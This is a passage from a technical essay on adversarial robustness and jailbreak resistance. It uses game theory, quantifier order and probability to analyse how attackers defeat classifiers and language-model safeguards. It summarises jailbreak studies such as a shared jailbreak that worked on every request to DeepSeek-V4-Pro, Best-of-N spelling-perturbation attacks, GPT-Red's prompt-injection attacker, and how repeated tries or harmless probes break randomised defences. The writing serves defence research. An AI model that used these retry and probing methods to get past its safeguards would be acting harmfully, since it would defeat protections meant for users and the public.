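The universal version guarantees less because S comes after δ, so a different set of images may survive each perturbation. In the ten-input example, the universal guarantee holds at 80%, yet no input survives every perturbation. Such a certificate would give a hospital no assurance about any one patient's scan.

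Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, developed the first general method for trained networks. They point out that the share of images with per-input certificates is already a valid floor, but an overly cautious one, because it lets the attacker use a different perturbation on each image. Their method has two steps:

1. For each image, compute a simple linear formula in δ that never exceeds the network's true margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the score of a wrong one. If the formula is positive for every wrong label, the network is certainly right.
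2. Search over all allowed δ for the one that leaves the fewest images certainly right. An exact optimiser does this, and its difficulty grows with the number of images and labels but not with the size of the network.

On images of handwritten digits, with changes of up to 32 on a scale of 255, per-input certificates covered 54.33% of the images for one network. The new method raised the guaranteed minimum to 67.0%. For the largest network at the same setting, neither method certified anything.

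The gain holds only against an attacker who uses a single pattern. A floor of 67% means that one pattern fools at most 33% of the images, so two patterns could fool up to 66% if the attacker picks the better one for each image. The floor would then be 34%, lower than the 54.33% that the per-input certificates guarantee against any number of patterns.

The proof also covers only the images in its batch. With a batch of one image, a shared perturbation is the same as a tailored one, so requiring a shared perturbation starts to help only as the batch grows. Zeng and colleagues use a statistical argument to extend the result to the whole population. For one network and a smaller limit on perturbation size, they used a batch of 1,000 images to conclude, with at least 90% confidence, that accuracy under any universal perturbation is above 84.73%.

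Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, tightened the method. They consider two images that each have a perturbation that fools the network, but no single perturbation that fools it on both. A verifier that treats the images separately cannot prove that no shared perturbation exists, because each image is vulnerable on its own. Zeng's team links the images through δ but computes the linear formula for each one independently. Banerjee and Singh adjust the formulas together to make them as tight as possible for the joint question.

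Developers can also train a network for this weaker goal. Standard robust training minimises the average over images of the worst error on each. In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) instead minimise the worst average error that one shared perturbation can cause. They cannot compute this quantity directly, so they use perturbations that fool at least k images to compute an upper bound. With k = 1 the bound is essentially the per-input objective, and larger k brings it closer to the universal one. In practice, they train the network on each image using perturbations computed for the other images in its batch, excluding the image's own.

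Giving up the per-input guarantee made their networks up to 10.3% more accurate on ordinary images than networks from existing certified training. Their certified lower bound on accuracy was 35.62%, compared with 1.51% for earlier training against universal perturbations, which came without proofs.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the attacker. Xu and Singh argue that attackers often cannot compute and apply a new perturbation for each input in real time, which is plausible for a moving car's camera. Banerjee and Singh add that a faulty sensor may distort every image in the same way without an attacker. Neither argument applies to someone who prepares files in advance and uploads them.

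### Universal over inputs, requests or models

The word "universal" needs a range, and researchers use it for at least three:

| Range | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | ∃a ∀x: B(f, x, a) | one pattern of pixels that fools a network on most photographs |
| Harmful requests | ∃a ∀q∈Q: B(f, q, a) | one text that gets a chatbot to help with a whole class of tasks |
| Models | ∃a ∀f∈F: B(f, q, a) | one text that works on several developers' products |

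Test photographs usually come from a large collection, and an attack's success rate on a random sample is a fair estimate of its success rate on the rest. But harmful requests come from a list that somebody wrote, so the result depends on which requests are in Q. A jailbreak that works on three quarters of the cyber requests meets FAR.AI's definition even if it fails on every request about biology.

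The order of quantifiers also matters when a claim about universal jailbreaks covers several models. "Every model has a universal jailbreak" (∀f ∃a ∀q) allows a different text for each model, while "one jailbreak is universal for every model" (∃a ∀f ∀q) requires the same text to work on all of them. FAR.AI's July results support neither claim for the four models it tested, because its testers found no universal jailbreak for two of them.

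An attack transfers if it was made for one model and also works on another. Transfer tends to be strongest between related models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a perturbation made for either of two related networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, fooled the other on about 73% of images, while one made for the unrelated GoogLeNet fooled VGG-16 on 39%. Zou and colleagues suggest that their suffixes worked so well on GPT models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

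*Security Stress Test*, a FAR.AI evaluation from May 2026 (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. But a jailbreak that somebody had written for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media worked unmodified on 100% of the requests and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes and needed more control over the model's input, each succeeded 99.6% of the time.

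Since one fixed text worked on every request in the test, the universal rate and the per-input rate were both 100%. The text was older than the model, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed even the weak test of resisting a list of attacks fixed in advance. This result is little evidence about whether the text would work on other developers' models. But Struppek and colleagues note that developers cannot patch already downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so the same text will keep working on those copies.

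An attacker who only wants a task done needs just one model that can do it and one prompt that gets that model to comply (∃f ∃a). The attack does not have to transfer to other models. If Claude Fable 5 refuses, the attacker can try DeepSeek-V4-Pro next.

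## Who chooses last: the order of moves as a game

An attacker who waits to see which models refuse before picking a target gains from choosing last. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other players' choices, gives a way to measure that gain. The claim ∃f ∀a describes a game in which the defender commits to a defence and the attacker replies, while ∀a ∃f describes one in which the attacker commits first and the defender replies.

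### The max–min inequality

Let loss(f, a) be the share of inputs on which attack a defeats defence f. The defender wants this number to be small and the attacker wants it to be large, so one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Game theorists call such a game zero-sum. If both play as well as they can, the two orders of play give

max over a of [min over f of loss(f, a)] (the attacker commits first)

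min over f of [max over a of loss(f, a)] (the defender commits first)

The max–min inequality states that the upper value never exceeds the lower one, so moving second never hurts. The proof takes two steps:

1. Take any defence f₀ and any attack a₀. Then min over f of loss(f, a₀) ≤ loss(f₀, a₀) ≤ max over a of loss(f₀, a).
2. The left end does not involve f₀ and the right end does not involve a₀. The inequality therefore still holds when a₀ is the attack that makes the left end largest and f₀ is the defence that makes the right end smallest.

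If the loss can only be 0 or 1, this is the rule that ∃f ∀a implies ∀a ∃f. If one defence resists every attack, then for each attack there is a defence that resists it, namely that same one.

### Two filters and two prompts

The two digit filters discussed earlier, f₁ against prompts with digits and f₂ against prompts without them, show how wide the gap can be.

| | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁, a prompt without digits | gets through | blocked |
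| a₂, a prompt with digits | blocked | gets through |

If the defender commits first, the attacker picks the prompt that gets past the chosen filter, so the defender always loses. Reversing the order lets the defender pick the filter that blocks the chosen prompt, and the defender never loses. The defender's loss is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, the widest gap possible.

Now suppose the defender picks f₁ with probability p and f₂ otherwise, and the attacker knows p but not the outcome. Prompt a₁ succeeds with probability p and a₂ with probability 1 − p. The attacker uses the prompt more likely to succeed, so the defender does best with p = ½ and loses half the time. If the attacker must commit first, it can choose between a₁ and a₂ by tossing a fair coin, and the defender then loses half the time with either filter. Moving second therefore no longer gives an advantage.

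An attacker who learns the outcome of the toss before choosing a prompt wins every time, as if the defender had not randomised. The figure of one half also assumes a single attempt. An attacker who can retry will soon get through.

### Von Neumann's minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the advantage of choosing last disappears in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, provided both players may randomise and care about their average result.

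To see why, we can plot each defence as a point whose coordinates are its losses to a₁ and a₂. Filter f₁ is at (1, 0), f₂ is at (0, 1), and their random mixtures fill the line segment between them. To guarantee a loss of at most v, the defender needs a mixture in the region where both coordinates are at most v. If no mixture lies in that region, some line separates the region from the mixtures, because both sets are convex. The slope of that line gives the odds at which the attacker can mix a₁ and a₂ so that every defence loses more than v on average. So for any v, either the defender can guarantee a loss of at most v or the attacker can guarantee a loss of more than v, and there is no gap between the two guarantees.

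Without randomising, the defender has only the two end points, and the argument fails. At v = 0.9 both points lie outside the region, but no line separates them from it, because the region contains their midpoint.

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) applies this to image classifiers by listing a finite set of leading attacks and defences. It uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the best odds for each player to use when choosing among them. Those odds are optimal only against the listed attacks, which are fixed in advance.

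The theorem also requires the players' interests to be exactly opposed. In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (2021), Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues drop that assumption and count the costs on both sides. In one well-known case, adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%. If all errors are equally costly, the defended network is the better choice only when more than about 17% of the images are adversarial. An attacker who finds attacks expensive may leave most images unaltered, and a defence designed for the worst case could then cost more than it saves.

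### Why deterministic classifiers may have no equilibrium

Von Neumann's theorem does not apply directly to image classifiers and perturbations because there are infinitely many of each. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied this infinite game in *Randomization matters*. The defender picks a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a continuous function. The attacker knows the classifier and the data distribution, has unlimited computing power, and can move each input by up to ε. The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium is "pure" if neither player randomises.

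The game as it stands can have a trivial equilibrium. If the two classes form overlapping bell curves, the attacker can push every point towards the boundary, including points too far away to cross it, and the defender cannot do better by moving the boundary. Pinot and colleagues regard this attacker as unrealistic and add a small charge, either for the share of points moved or for the average distance. No pure equilibrium then exists. For the charge per point, the reason is roughly this:

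1. The attacker moves only points close enough to cross the boundary, and carries all of those across.
2. The strip next to the boundary on the side of class A now holds no points of class A, so the few points of class B there are in the majority. The defender's best reply is to relabel the strip as B.
3. The boundary has now moved, so the old attack is no longer the best one.

Pinot and colleagues conclude that the max–min inequality is strict in this game, so an attack meant to work on any classifier is always worse than one tailored to a known classifier. The absence of an equilibrium is not quite enough to prove this, because in an infinite game the two orders of moves can still have the same value if a player can approach the best result but never reach it. For example, if the defender must name a positive number and loses that amount, the value is 0 in either order, but no positive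 number achieves it.

Pinot and colleagues infer from this result that adversarial training will never achieve a perfect defence, because once the classifier has learned to resist one attack, a different attack is optimal. The inference depends on the penalty imposed on the attacker. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) shows that without this penalty, there are pure strategies from which neither player can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by switching.

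Even when an equilibrium exists, training may not reach it. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) analysed linear classifiers facing an attacker who perturbs inputs even when it makes no difference. Suppose a feature averages +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, and the attacker can shift it by 0.3. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.2 and +0.2. Retraining makes the weight negative, so the attacker shifts the averages the other way, to +0.4 and −0.4. Retraining then makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues proved that with enough such features, training never converges, even though the game has an equilibrium and the only equilibrium classifier ignores all of these features.

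Pinot's team also proved that, against their penalized attacker, a random mixture can beat any deterministic classifier. The mixture combines the original classifier with the one that does best against the optimal attack on the original. In a small example, 8 points were open to attack. Adversarial training protected 5 of them but exposed 4 others, leaving 7 exposed. The mixture left 2 points fully exposed and another 9 exposed half the time, for an average of 6.5 exposed points.

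On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a trained mixture of two networks kept 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) traced this advantage to a weak attack, which followed the average gradient of the two networks. That can produce a perturbation that fools neither network, even when each could be fooled separately. The paper's own attack goes through the networks one at a time, and against it the mixture did worse than a single adversarially trained network. The theorem still holds because it concerns an exact best reply, which the second network only approximated.

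### Equilibria when both sides randomise

Pinot's team left open whether an equilibrium exists when both players randomise. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, answered the question for an attacker who faces no penalty. They begin with a simple example in which half the data is blue and sits at 0 on a line, and the other half is red and split evenly between −1 and 1. Classifier f₁ labels everything below −½ red and the rest blue, while f₂ labels everything above ½ red and the rest blue. Without an attack, each misclassifies a quarter of the data.

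The attacker may move each point by at most 1. If the defender uses only f₁, the attacker can make every label wrong by moving the blue points to −1 and the red points to 0. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between f₁ and f₂, both classifiers still misclassify the red points at 0. But only f₁ misclassifies a blue point at −1, and only f₂ misclassifies one at 1, so the attack on the blue points works half the time. The total error falls from 100% to 75%.

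If the attacker always moves the blue points to 1, the defender can switch to f₁ and reduce the error to 50%. The attacker prevents this by also tossing a coin for each blue point. Neither player can then improve, and the error stays at 75%.

The general theorem covers any loss that is bounded, never negative and upper semi-continuous (roughly, the loss at an input is never lower than the level it approaches at nearby inputs). The error of an ordinary neural network qualifies if an input exactly on the decision boundary counts as an error. Under these conditions, the two orders have equal values once both players can randomise. Meunier and colleagues prove that the attacker always has an optimal strategy. The defender has one if the set of classifiers is finite or meets some further conditions. Otherwise the defender can only get arbitrarily close to the optimum. *Towards Optimal Randomized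 Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) extends the result to a slightly different version of the game.

The theorem shows only that an attacker who studies an optimally randomised defence does no better than one who commits to the best random attack in advance. The common value can still be high, as in the example, where three quarters of the answers are wrong at equilibrium.

Finding the optimal mixture is hard because even computing the best attack on a given mixture is usually intractable. With approximate methods, Meunier and colleagues improved on adversarial training by just over one percentage point on CIFAR-10. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

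Some random defences can be made deterministic. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) draws random settings in advance and takes a majority vote among the resulting classifiers. The number of settings needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks, and the resulting deterministic classifier is nearly as robust. Voting helps when the random classifier is right clearly more than half the time, but it doesn't help with the two digit filters, because any vote amounts to choosing one filter, and each has a prompt that gets past it.

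### Self-play training and its equilibrium claims

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models by setting an attacker model against a defender model, and some justify the method by what would hold at equilibrium. In Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, one model plays both roles. It rewrites a request as the attacker and answers the new prompt as the defender. In the idealised game, a judge model scores an unsafe reply −1 and a safe one 0 or more. Their theorem states that a defender at a Nash equilibrium replies safely to every prompt:

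1. Suppose some prompt drew an unsafe reply. An attacker could send it every time and hold the defender's score to −1.
2. The attacker at equilibrium must do at least as well, so the defender's score there is −1.
3. A defender that refused everything would score at least 0. The equilibrium defender could gain by switching, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues state that this does not guarantee that training converges to an equilibrium. Their actual training also adds other rewards, which they interpret as constraints on the players, including a rule that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They maintain that the theorem still applies unchanged, but the defender in step 3 refuses everything, so that rule excludes it.

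A repaired proof would need a defender that is safe on every harmful prompt and helpful on every harmless one. If every prompt has an acceptable reply (a ∀∃ statement), such a defender exists as a mathematical function, because a table could list one acceptable reply for each prompt. This table is a Skolem function. A network with a fixed number of weights may be unable to represent it, and training covers only a tiny part of it.

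The test results suggest that the trained models were far from this ideal. During training, the defender's replies were harmless close to 100% of the time. PAIR, an attack that repeatedly refines a single prompt, succeeded 11% to 19% of the time against three of the trained models, down from a range of 22% to 31%. X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several turns and so falls outside the single-prompt theorem, succeeded 62% to 80% of the time. These tests used different judges from the one in training, so some failures may be disagreements about what counts as unsafe.

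*MAGIC* (2026) explicitly models a game in which the attacker sends a prompt and the defender then replies. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the defender gives the best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. *MAGIC* shows that the defender is then safe whatever the prompt. Training cannot confirm that the defender's replies are best for every prompt, because it scores only replies to prompts that come up. Although the defender moves last in each conversation, developers fix its weights before release. An attacker can study the released model before choosing a prompt, so the order is again ∃f ∀a.

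Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, reject the zero-sum model because an attacker whose reward is the reverse of the defender's could win by making the defender produce gibberish. They instead reward the attacker when the defender helps with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones, and they use separate networks for the two roles. They show that their game has a unique equilibrium if each player's policy is a table with its own entry for every prompt.

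That equilibrium would not guarantee safety either. The training objective penalises the defender for moving away from its original model, so every reply the original model could give keeps a nonzero probability as long as rewards are finite. In tests, three adaptive attack methods still succeeded 7% to 25% of the time, down from 43% to 62% against the original models.

Training against an attacker that keeps improving can be useful even without an equilibrium. When Paulus and colleagues stopped improving the attacker, the success rate of one set of stored jailbreaks rose from 8.5% to 16.6%.

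The largest published effort is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which trained an attacker to write prompt injections, using about as much computing power as the later stages of training a recent GPT-5 model. Early attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the team used many defenders. In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. Later versions of that attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly all versions of the defender, which looks more like progress than like the endless cycle that Balcan and colleagues describe.

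OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts. The order of training matters here because the defender moved last, after GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could still query GPT-5.6 and revise its text, but a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might well do better. Wallace and colleagues plan to keep training stronger attackers and describe robustness as "far from solved".

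### Letting the defender see the test inputs

A defender who sees each prompt before choosing between the two digit filters can block every attack by picking whichever filter blocks that prompt. Any prompt either contains a digit or does not, so the same rule also blocks every harmless prompt. Moving last helps the defender only if they can do it without blocking every prompt.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) showed how to limit those rejections in *Beyond Perturbations*. Their learner receives labelled training examples from an ordinary distribution P, then a set of unlabelled test inputs that an attacker may have chosen with no limit on perturbation size. It chooses a classifier, which may abstain on some inputs, only after seeing both sets. For any family of rules of limited complexity, they guarantee few errors on the test inputs and few rejections of ordinary inputs from P. No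 such guarantee existed before, even for rules as simple as intervals on a line.

Intervals also show why the learner needs both to abstain and to see the test inputs before choosing a classifier. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" inside one short, unknown interval and "no" elsewhere, and a thousand training examples spread along the line are all "no". The interval must lie in a gap between neighbouring examples, but the data do not show which one. An attacker who knows the answer puts every test input inside the interval. A classifier fixed in advance can answer "no" in that gap and get every test input wrong, or abstain in all the gaps and reject nearly every input. A learner that sees the test inputs crowded into one gap can abstain only there, and so reject very few inputs from ordinary users. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) credits Goldwasser's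 team with proving that unlabelled test inputs are necessary, and *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that arbitrary test inputs also require abstention.

*Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021) avoids the need for abstention by limiting the attacker to a known set of perturbations. Its learner also sees the test inputs before choosing a rule. It looks for a rule that gives each perturbed input the same label as every original the attacker could have turned into it, including the actual original, which the learner never sees.

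An attacker can anticipate that the defender will adapt. Let D be the learning procedure and T the set of test inputs, so that D(T) is the resulting classifier. Goldwasser's guarantee has the form ∃D ∀T, which means the defender fixes D before the attacker chooses T, and D then produces the classifier. The bound on the error rate therefore holds even if the attacker knows D and chooses T accordingly.

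Such an attacker could still exploit the system's ability to abstain. The limit on rejections applies to an average over ordinary inputs, so it would not rule out an attack that places many test inputs close to one person's inputs and makes the system reject that person. An adaptive defence without a proof over all T has no comparable protection, because the attacker can study D and choose T last.

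These methods also need the whole set of test inputs before they give their first answer. A chatbot must answer each prompt as it arrives, so an attacker can read the reply before choosing the next prompt. Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness*, study a defence that improves over repeated rounds, in each of which the learner shows the attacker a classifier, receives an input, and updates. If the attacker always returns a fresh, typical error, the learner reaches a low error rate with exponentially fewer examples than ordinary learning theory requires.

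An attacker who foresees this has no reason to help the learner and could return the same error every time, which would teach the learner very little. In that case, the theorem guarantees only that the attacker's inputs differ in some way from typical errors. Głuch and Urbanke hope that future defences could detect the difference, but they do not yet have a method that does.

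## Secret randomness and repeated attempts

An attacker who reads each reply before writing the next prompt may learn about random choices the defender meant to keep secret. A defence that relies on such choices can offer two guarantees that sound alike. One is that any given attack will probably fail, and the other is that the random choices will probably make every attack fail.

### Probability before or after "for every attack"

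With r again for the defender's randomness and δ (delta) for a small probability, the two guarantees are

∀a∈A: Pr over r [B(f, a, r)] ≤ δ (any given attack probably fails)

Pr over r [∃a∈A: B(f, a, r)] ≤ δ (probably no attack succeeds)

In the upper line, the attacker chooses the attack before r is drawn, so the attack cannot depend on r. In the lower line, the draw comes first, so the guarantee covers even an attacker who sees r and then picks the best attack against it. The lower line implies the upper one, because any draw that lets a given attack through lets at least one attack through.

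The upper line does not imply the lower one. Suppose a system switches off its safeguards whenever a prompt begins with a secret four-digit code, which the developer chose at random. Each of the 10,000 possible codes has a one in 10,000 chance of being right, so the upper line holds with δ = 0.01%. But whichever code the developer chose, some prompt begins with it, so the probability in the lower line is 100%.

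The usual way to get from the upper guarantee to the lower one is the union bound. It states that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. If A contains |A| attacks, and each succeeds with probability at most δ, then

Pr over r [∃a∈A: B(f, a, r)] ≤ |A| × δ.

With 10,000 attacks and a one-in-a-million failure chance for each, the bound is 1%. It holds even if the failures are not independent and the attacker knows r when choosing from the list.

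The bound becomes useless when A is the set of all short texts. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of twenty tokens. If each string has a one in a million chance of failure, the bound is about 10⁸⁸, but every probability is already at most 1. For a bound of 1%, each string would need a failure chance of about 10⁻⁹⁶, which no test could measure.

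The lower guarantee can still hold when the bound is useless. The sum counts a draw once for every attack it lets through, so it overestimates the chance that at least one attack succeeds when the same draw lets several through. Suppose the safeguards fail to load on one start-up in a million and otherwise block everything. Each of the 10⁹⁴ strings then has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is also one in a million. With the four-digit code, every attack needs a different draw, so the sum (10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1) is exact.

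### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

The same problem arises in online algorithms, which must answer each request before seeing the next. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) compares an algorithm's performance with that of a better way of serving the same requests, and distinguishes adversaries by what they can see. An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm's full description but must choose the whole sequence of requests before the algorithm starts. An adaptive adversary chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers.

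An oblivious adversary is not limited to fixed attacks. It may study f as closely as it likes and is ignorant only of r.

One example is a cache with room for K pages of data. When a program requests a page that is not in the cache, the algorithm must evict another page to make room. An adversary can predict which page a deterministic algorithm will evict and request that page next, so every request misses. Even the best deterministic algorithm can miss K times as often as an optimal algorithm that knows all the requests in advance. Random eviction hides the choice from an oblivious adversary, and the best achievable ratio falls to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. For a cache of 100 pages, the two ratios are 100 and about 5.2. An adaptive adversary sees which page was evicted and can request it next. Against one kind of adaptive adversary, the ratio for random eviction is K again.

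Ben-David and colleagues also consider a stronger adaptive adversary, which waits until the end and then works out the cheapest way to serve the requests it has made. They prove that randomness gives no help at all against it. If a randomised algorithm achieves some ratio against every such adversary, a deterministic algorithm achieves it too. The proof treats requests and answers as moves in a game:

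1. Suppose the requester had a strategy that pushed every deterministic algorithm above the ratio. A randomised algorithm is a mixture of deterministic ones, so the strategy would push its average above the ratio too. This contradicts the assumption, so the requester has no winning strategy.
2. A winning strategy for the requester has the form "there is a request such that, for every answer, there is a request such that …". Its denial is "for every request there is an answer such that, for every request, there is an answer …".
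3. That denial describes a winning strategy for the side that answers, and such a strategy is a deterministic algorithm.

Step 2 applies the ordinary rule for negating a quantified sentence to a long chain of quantifiers. This works here because each request has finitely many possible answers. The theorem does not provide a way to compute the deterministic algorithm, and in some games no program can compute it.

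### A sketch that fails when the stream depends on its answers

A streaming algorithm reads a long sequence of items once, with too little memory to keep a count for each. The usual guarantee for a randomised streaming algorithm applies to a stream that is fixed before the randomness is drawn. In *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms*, Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues (2020) show that this guarantee can fail badly if the person supplying the stream sees the algorithm's answers as it runs.

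One example is the AMS sketch, a classic method for estimating the sum of the squares of all the item counts. The sketch keeps several running totals. For each total, every item has a secret random sign, and each arrival of the item adds or subtracts 1 accordingly. The estimate is the average of the squared totals. With enough totals, it is accurate with good probability on any stream fixed in advance.

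The attack is easiest to follow with a single total. Suppose one item with a plus sign has arrived ten times, so the total is 10 and both the estimate and the true value are 100. The attacker adds a new item. If the estimate rises, the attacker moves on to another item. If it falls, the new item has a minus sign, and the attacker adds it a second time. After twenty new items, ten of each sign, the total is 10 + 10 − 20 = 0, so the estimate is 0, while the true value is 100 + (10 × 1) + (10 × 4) = 150.

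A real sketch averages many totals, and the attacker sees only the average, but nearly the same rule works. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove that it pushes the estimate below half the true value with probability 9/10. The number of updates needed grows only in proportion to the number of totals, so a larger sketch delays the attack but doesn't prevent it.

A deterministic algorithm would be immune because it has no secret to leak, but for this problem it needs memory proportional to the number of possible items. The paper offers two fixes that use less memory for streams without deletions. The first runs several independent sketches and keeps displaying the same number until the true value has changed noticeably. It then displays a new number from the next sketch and stops using that sketch, so by the time an answer reveals anything about a sketch's signs, the sketch is no longer in use.

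The other repair runs a single sketch with a tiny failure probability and rounds its answers so that they seldom change. An attacker who follows a fixed rule reacts only to the answers, so each possible sequence of answers leads to exactly one stream. The union bound has to cover only those streams, and rounding limits how many there are.

Later work reduced the memory needed for such protection. *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (2020) combines the answers of many copies in a way that hides each copy's randomness. For streams without deletions, *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) gives a general method that needs only logarithmic factors more memory than an ordinary algorithm. However, researchers have proved that some streaming problems need far more memory when the stream is adaptive.

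### Secrets fixed once

An AI developer can draw a secret once, before release, or draw new randomness for every query. Suppose the developer chooses between the two digit filters by tossing a coin at installation. An attacker can send a harmless prompt that contains a digit, see whether the system blocks it, and know from then on which filter is running.

How fast an attacker learns a secret depends on how much the system's responses vary. Suppose each prompt has at most a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, over the choice of secret, and the attacker follows a fixed rule and sees only "blocked" until a prompt succeeds. The rule determines which prompt follows nine blocks, and likewise every other prompt, so the attacker could have written the whole list in advance. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is at most N in a million.

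Harmless probes change this, because the attacker can learn from which ones the defence blocks. Twenty yes-or-no answers have more than a million possible combinations, and each may lead the attacker to a different final prompt. The union bound then no longer rules out an attack that always succeeds. Numerical scores can reveal even more per query.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) uses a secret of this kind to detect altered images. It compares a network's representation of an image with that of a copy in which each pixel value has moved to a neighbouring prime number. A secret bit for each pixel decides whether the value moves up or down, so 38 becomes either 41 or 37. The paper bounds the effect of a given perturbation with high probability. A bound of this form does not automatically cover a perturbation that an attacker has fitted to the detector's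 answers, although the paper also reports good results in tests with adaptive attackers.

One of their results does not depend on secrecy. If a change to a pixel is small enough, the pixel's rounded value stays the same whichever way its bit is set. At their example resolution, the change can be at most 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than half of 1/255, the smallest change they consider typical of attacks on images.

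### Fresh randomness and persistent attackers

If the defence draws r afresh for every query, knowledge of the last draw is worthless for the next. But the same attack also gets another chance. When tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

At p = 1%, 300 tries all fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the attacker succeeds about 95% of the time.

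| Chance per try | 100 tries | 300 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 63% |

To keep an attacker's chance of success over 300 tries below 5%, a defender would need a failure chance of about one in 5,800 per try, or some way to limit the number of tries, such as banning accounts. Mixed strategies have the same weakness. If the defender tosses a new coin for each prompt to choose between the two digit filters, an attacker with five tries succeeds at least once 97% of the time.

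Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. They tested it on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on the label. They compared this with a deterministic version that reuses the same noise every time. An attacker who resubmitted the same image gained nothing against the deterministic version, but the random version's accuracy kept falling, even with 100 noisy copies per vote, the number in the original defence.

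Using a fixed noise pattern that the attacker knows voids the certificate from randomised smoothing, because the proof assumes the attacker does not know the noise. However, Lucas and colleagues found that knowing the pattern hardly helped an actual attack. Fixing the noise did more harm to DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it with an image-generating model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three matched the accuracy with fresh noise. Using three patterns seems a reasonable compromise, because someone who resubmits the same image gets at most three different chances.

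Lucas and colleagues conclude that defences should avoid randomness whenever possible. They are right that this helps against an attacker who resubmits the same input, but it doesn't help against one who changes the input slightly each time. For example, a defender could compute the noise from the input and a secret key. Identical inputs would then always get identical noise, but changing one pixel or one letter would still produce a new draw.

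### Repeated sampling against language models

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested how often an attacker can succeed by repeatedly making such small changes. Their program randomly changed the spelling and capitalisation of a harmful request and kept trying until the model complied. With up to 10,000 tries for each of 159 requests, it succeeded on 89% of them against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time, while 100 altered tries succeeded on 41% of the requests.

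Both the altered wording and chance in the model's replies contributed to these results. When the researchers resubmitted a successful prompt, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time, so most of the successes show that a prompt works for some random draw r (∃r), not for every draw (∀r).

Those models are no longer current, and simple spelling changes do much worse against some newer defences. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of search 100 tries against three open-weight models protected by SAGE, which tells a model to assess a request before answering it. The search succeeded on at most 3% of requests on each model. A different attack disguised the request in one fixed way. A single try with that disguise worked less than 5% of the time on every model, but resubmitting the disguised request unchanged succeeded on 67%, 22% and 15%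 of requests. Those three figures fell to 24%, 8% and 1% when only replies with usable details were counted.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to SAGE's design. The model gives its safety verdict and its answer in the same randomly sampled reply, so each attempt also produces a new verdict. They recommend a separate, deterministic check. Such a check must still handle varied wording. In one comparison, varying the text raised the number of requests that got past a classifier from 13 to 57 out of 100.

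### Correlated attempts

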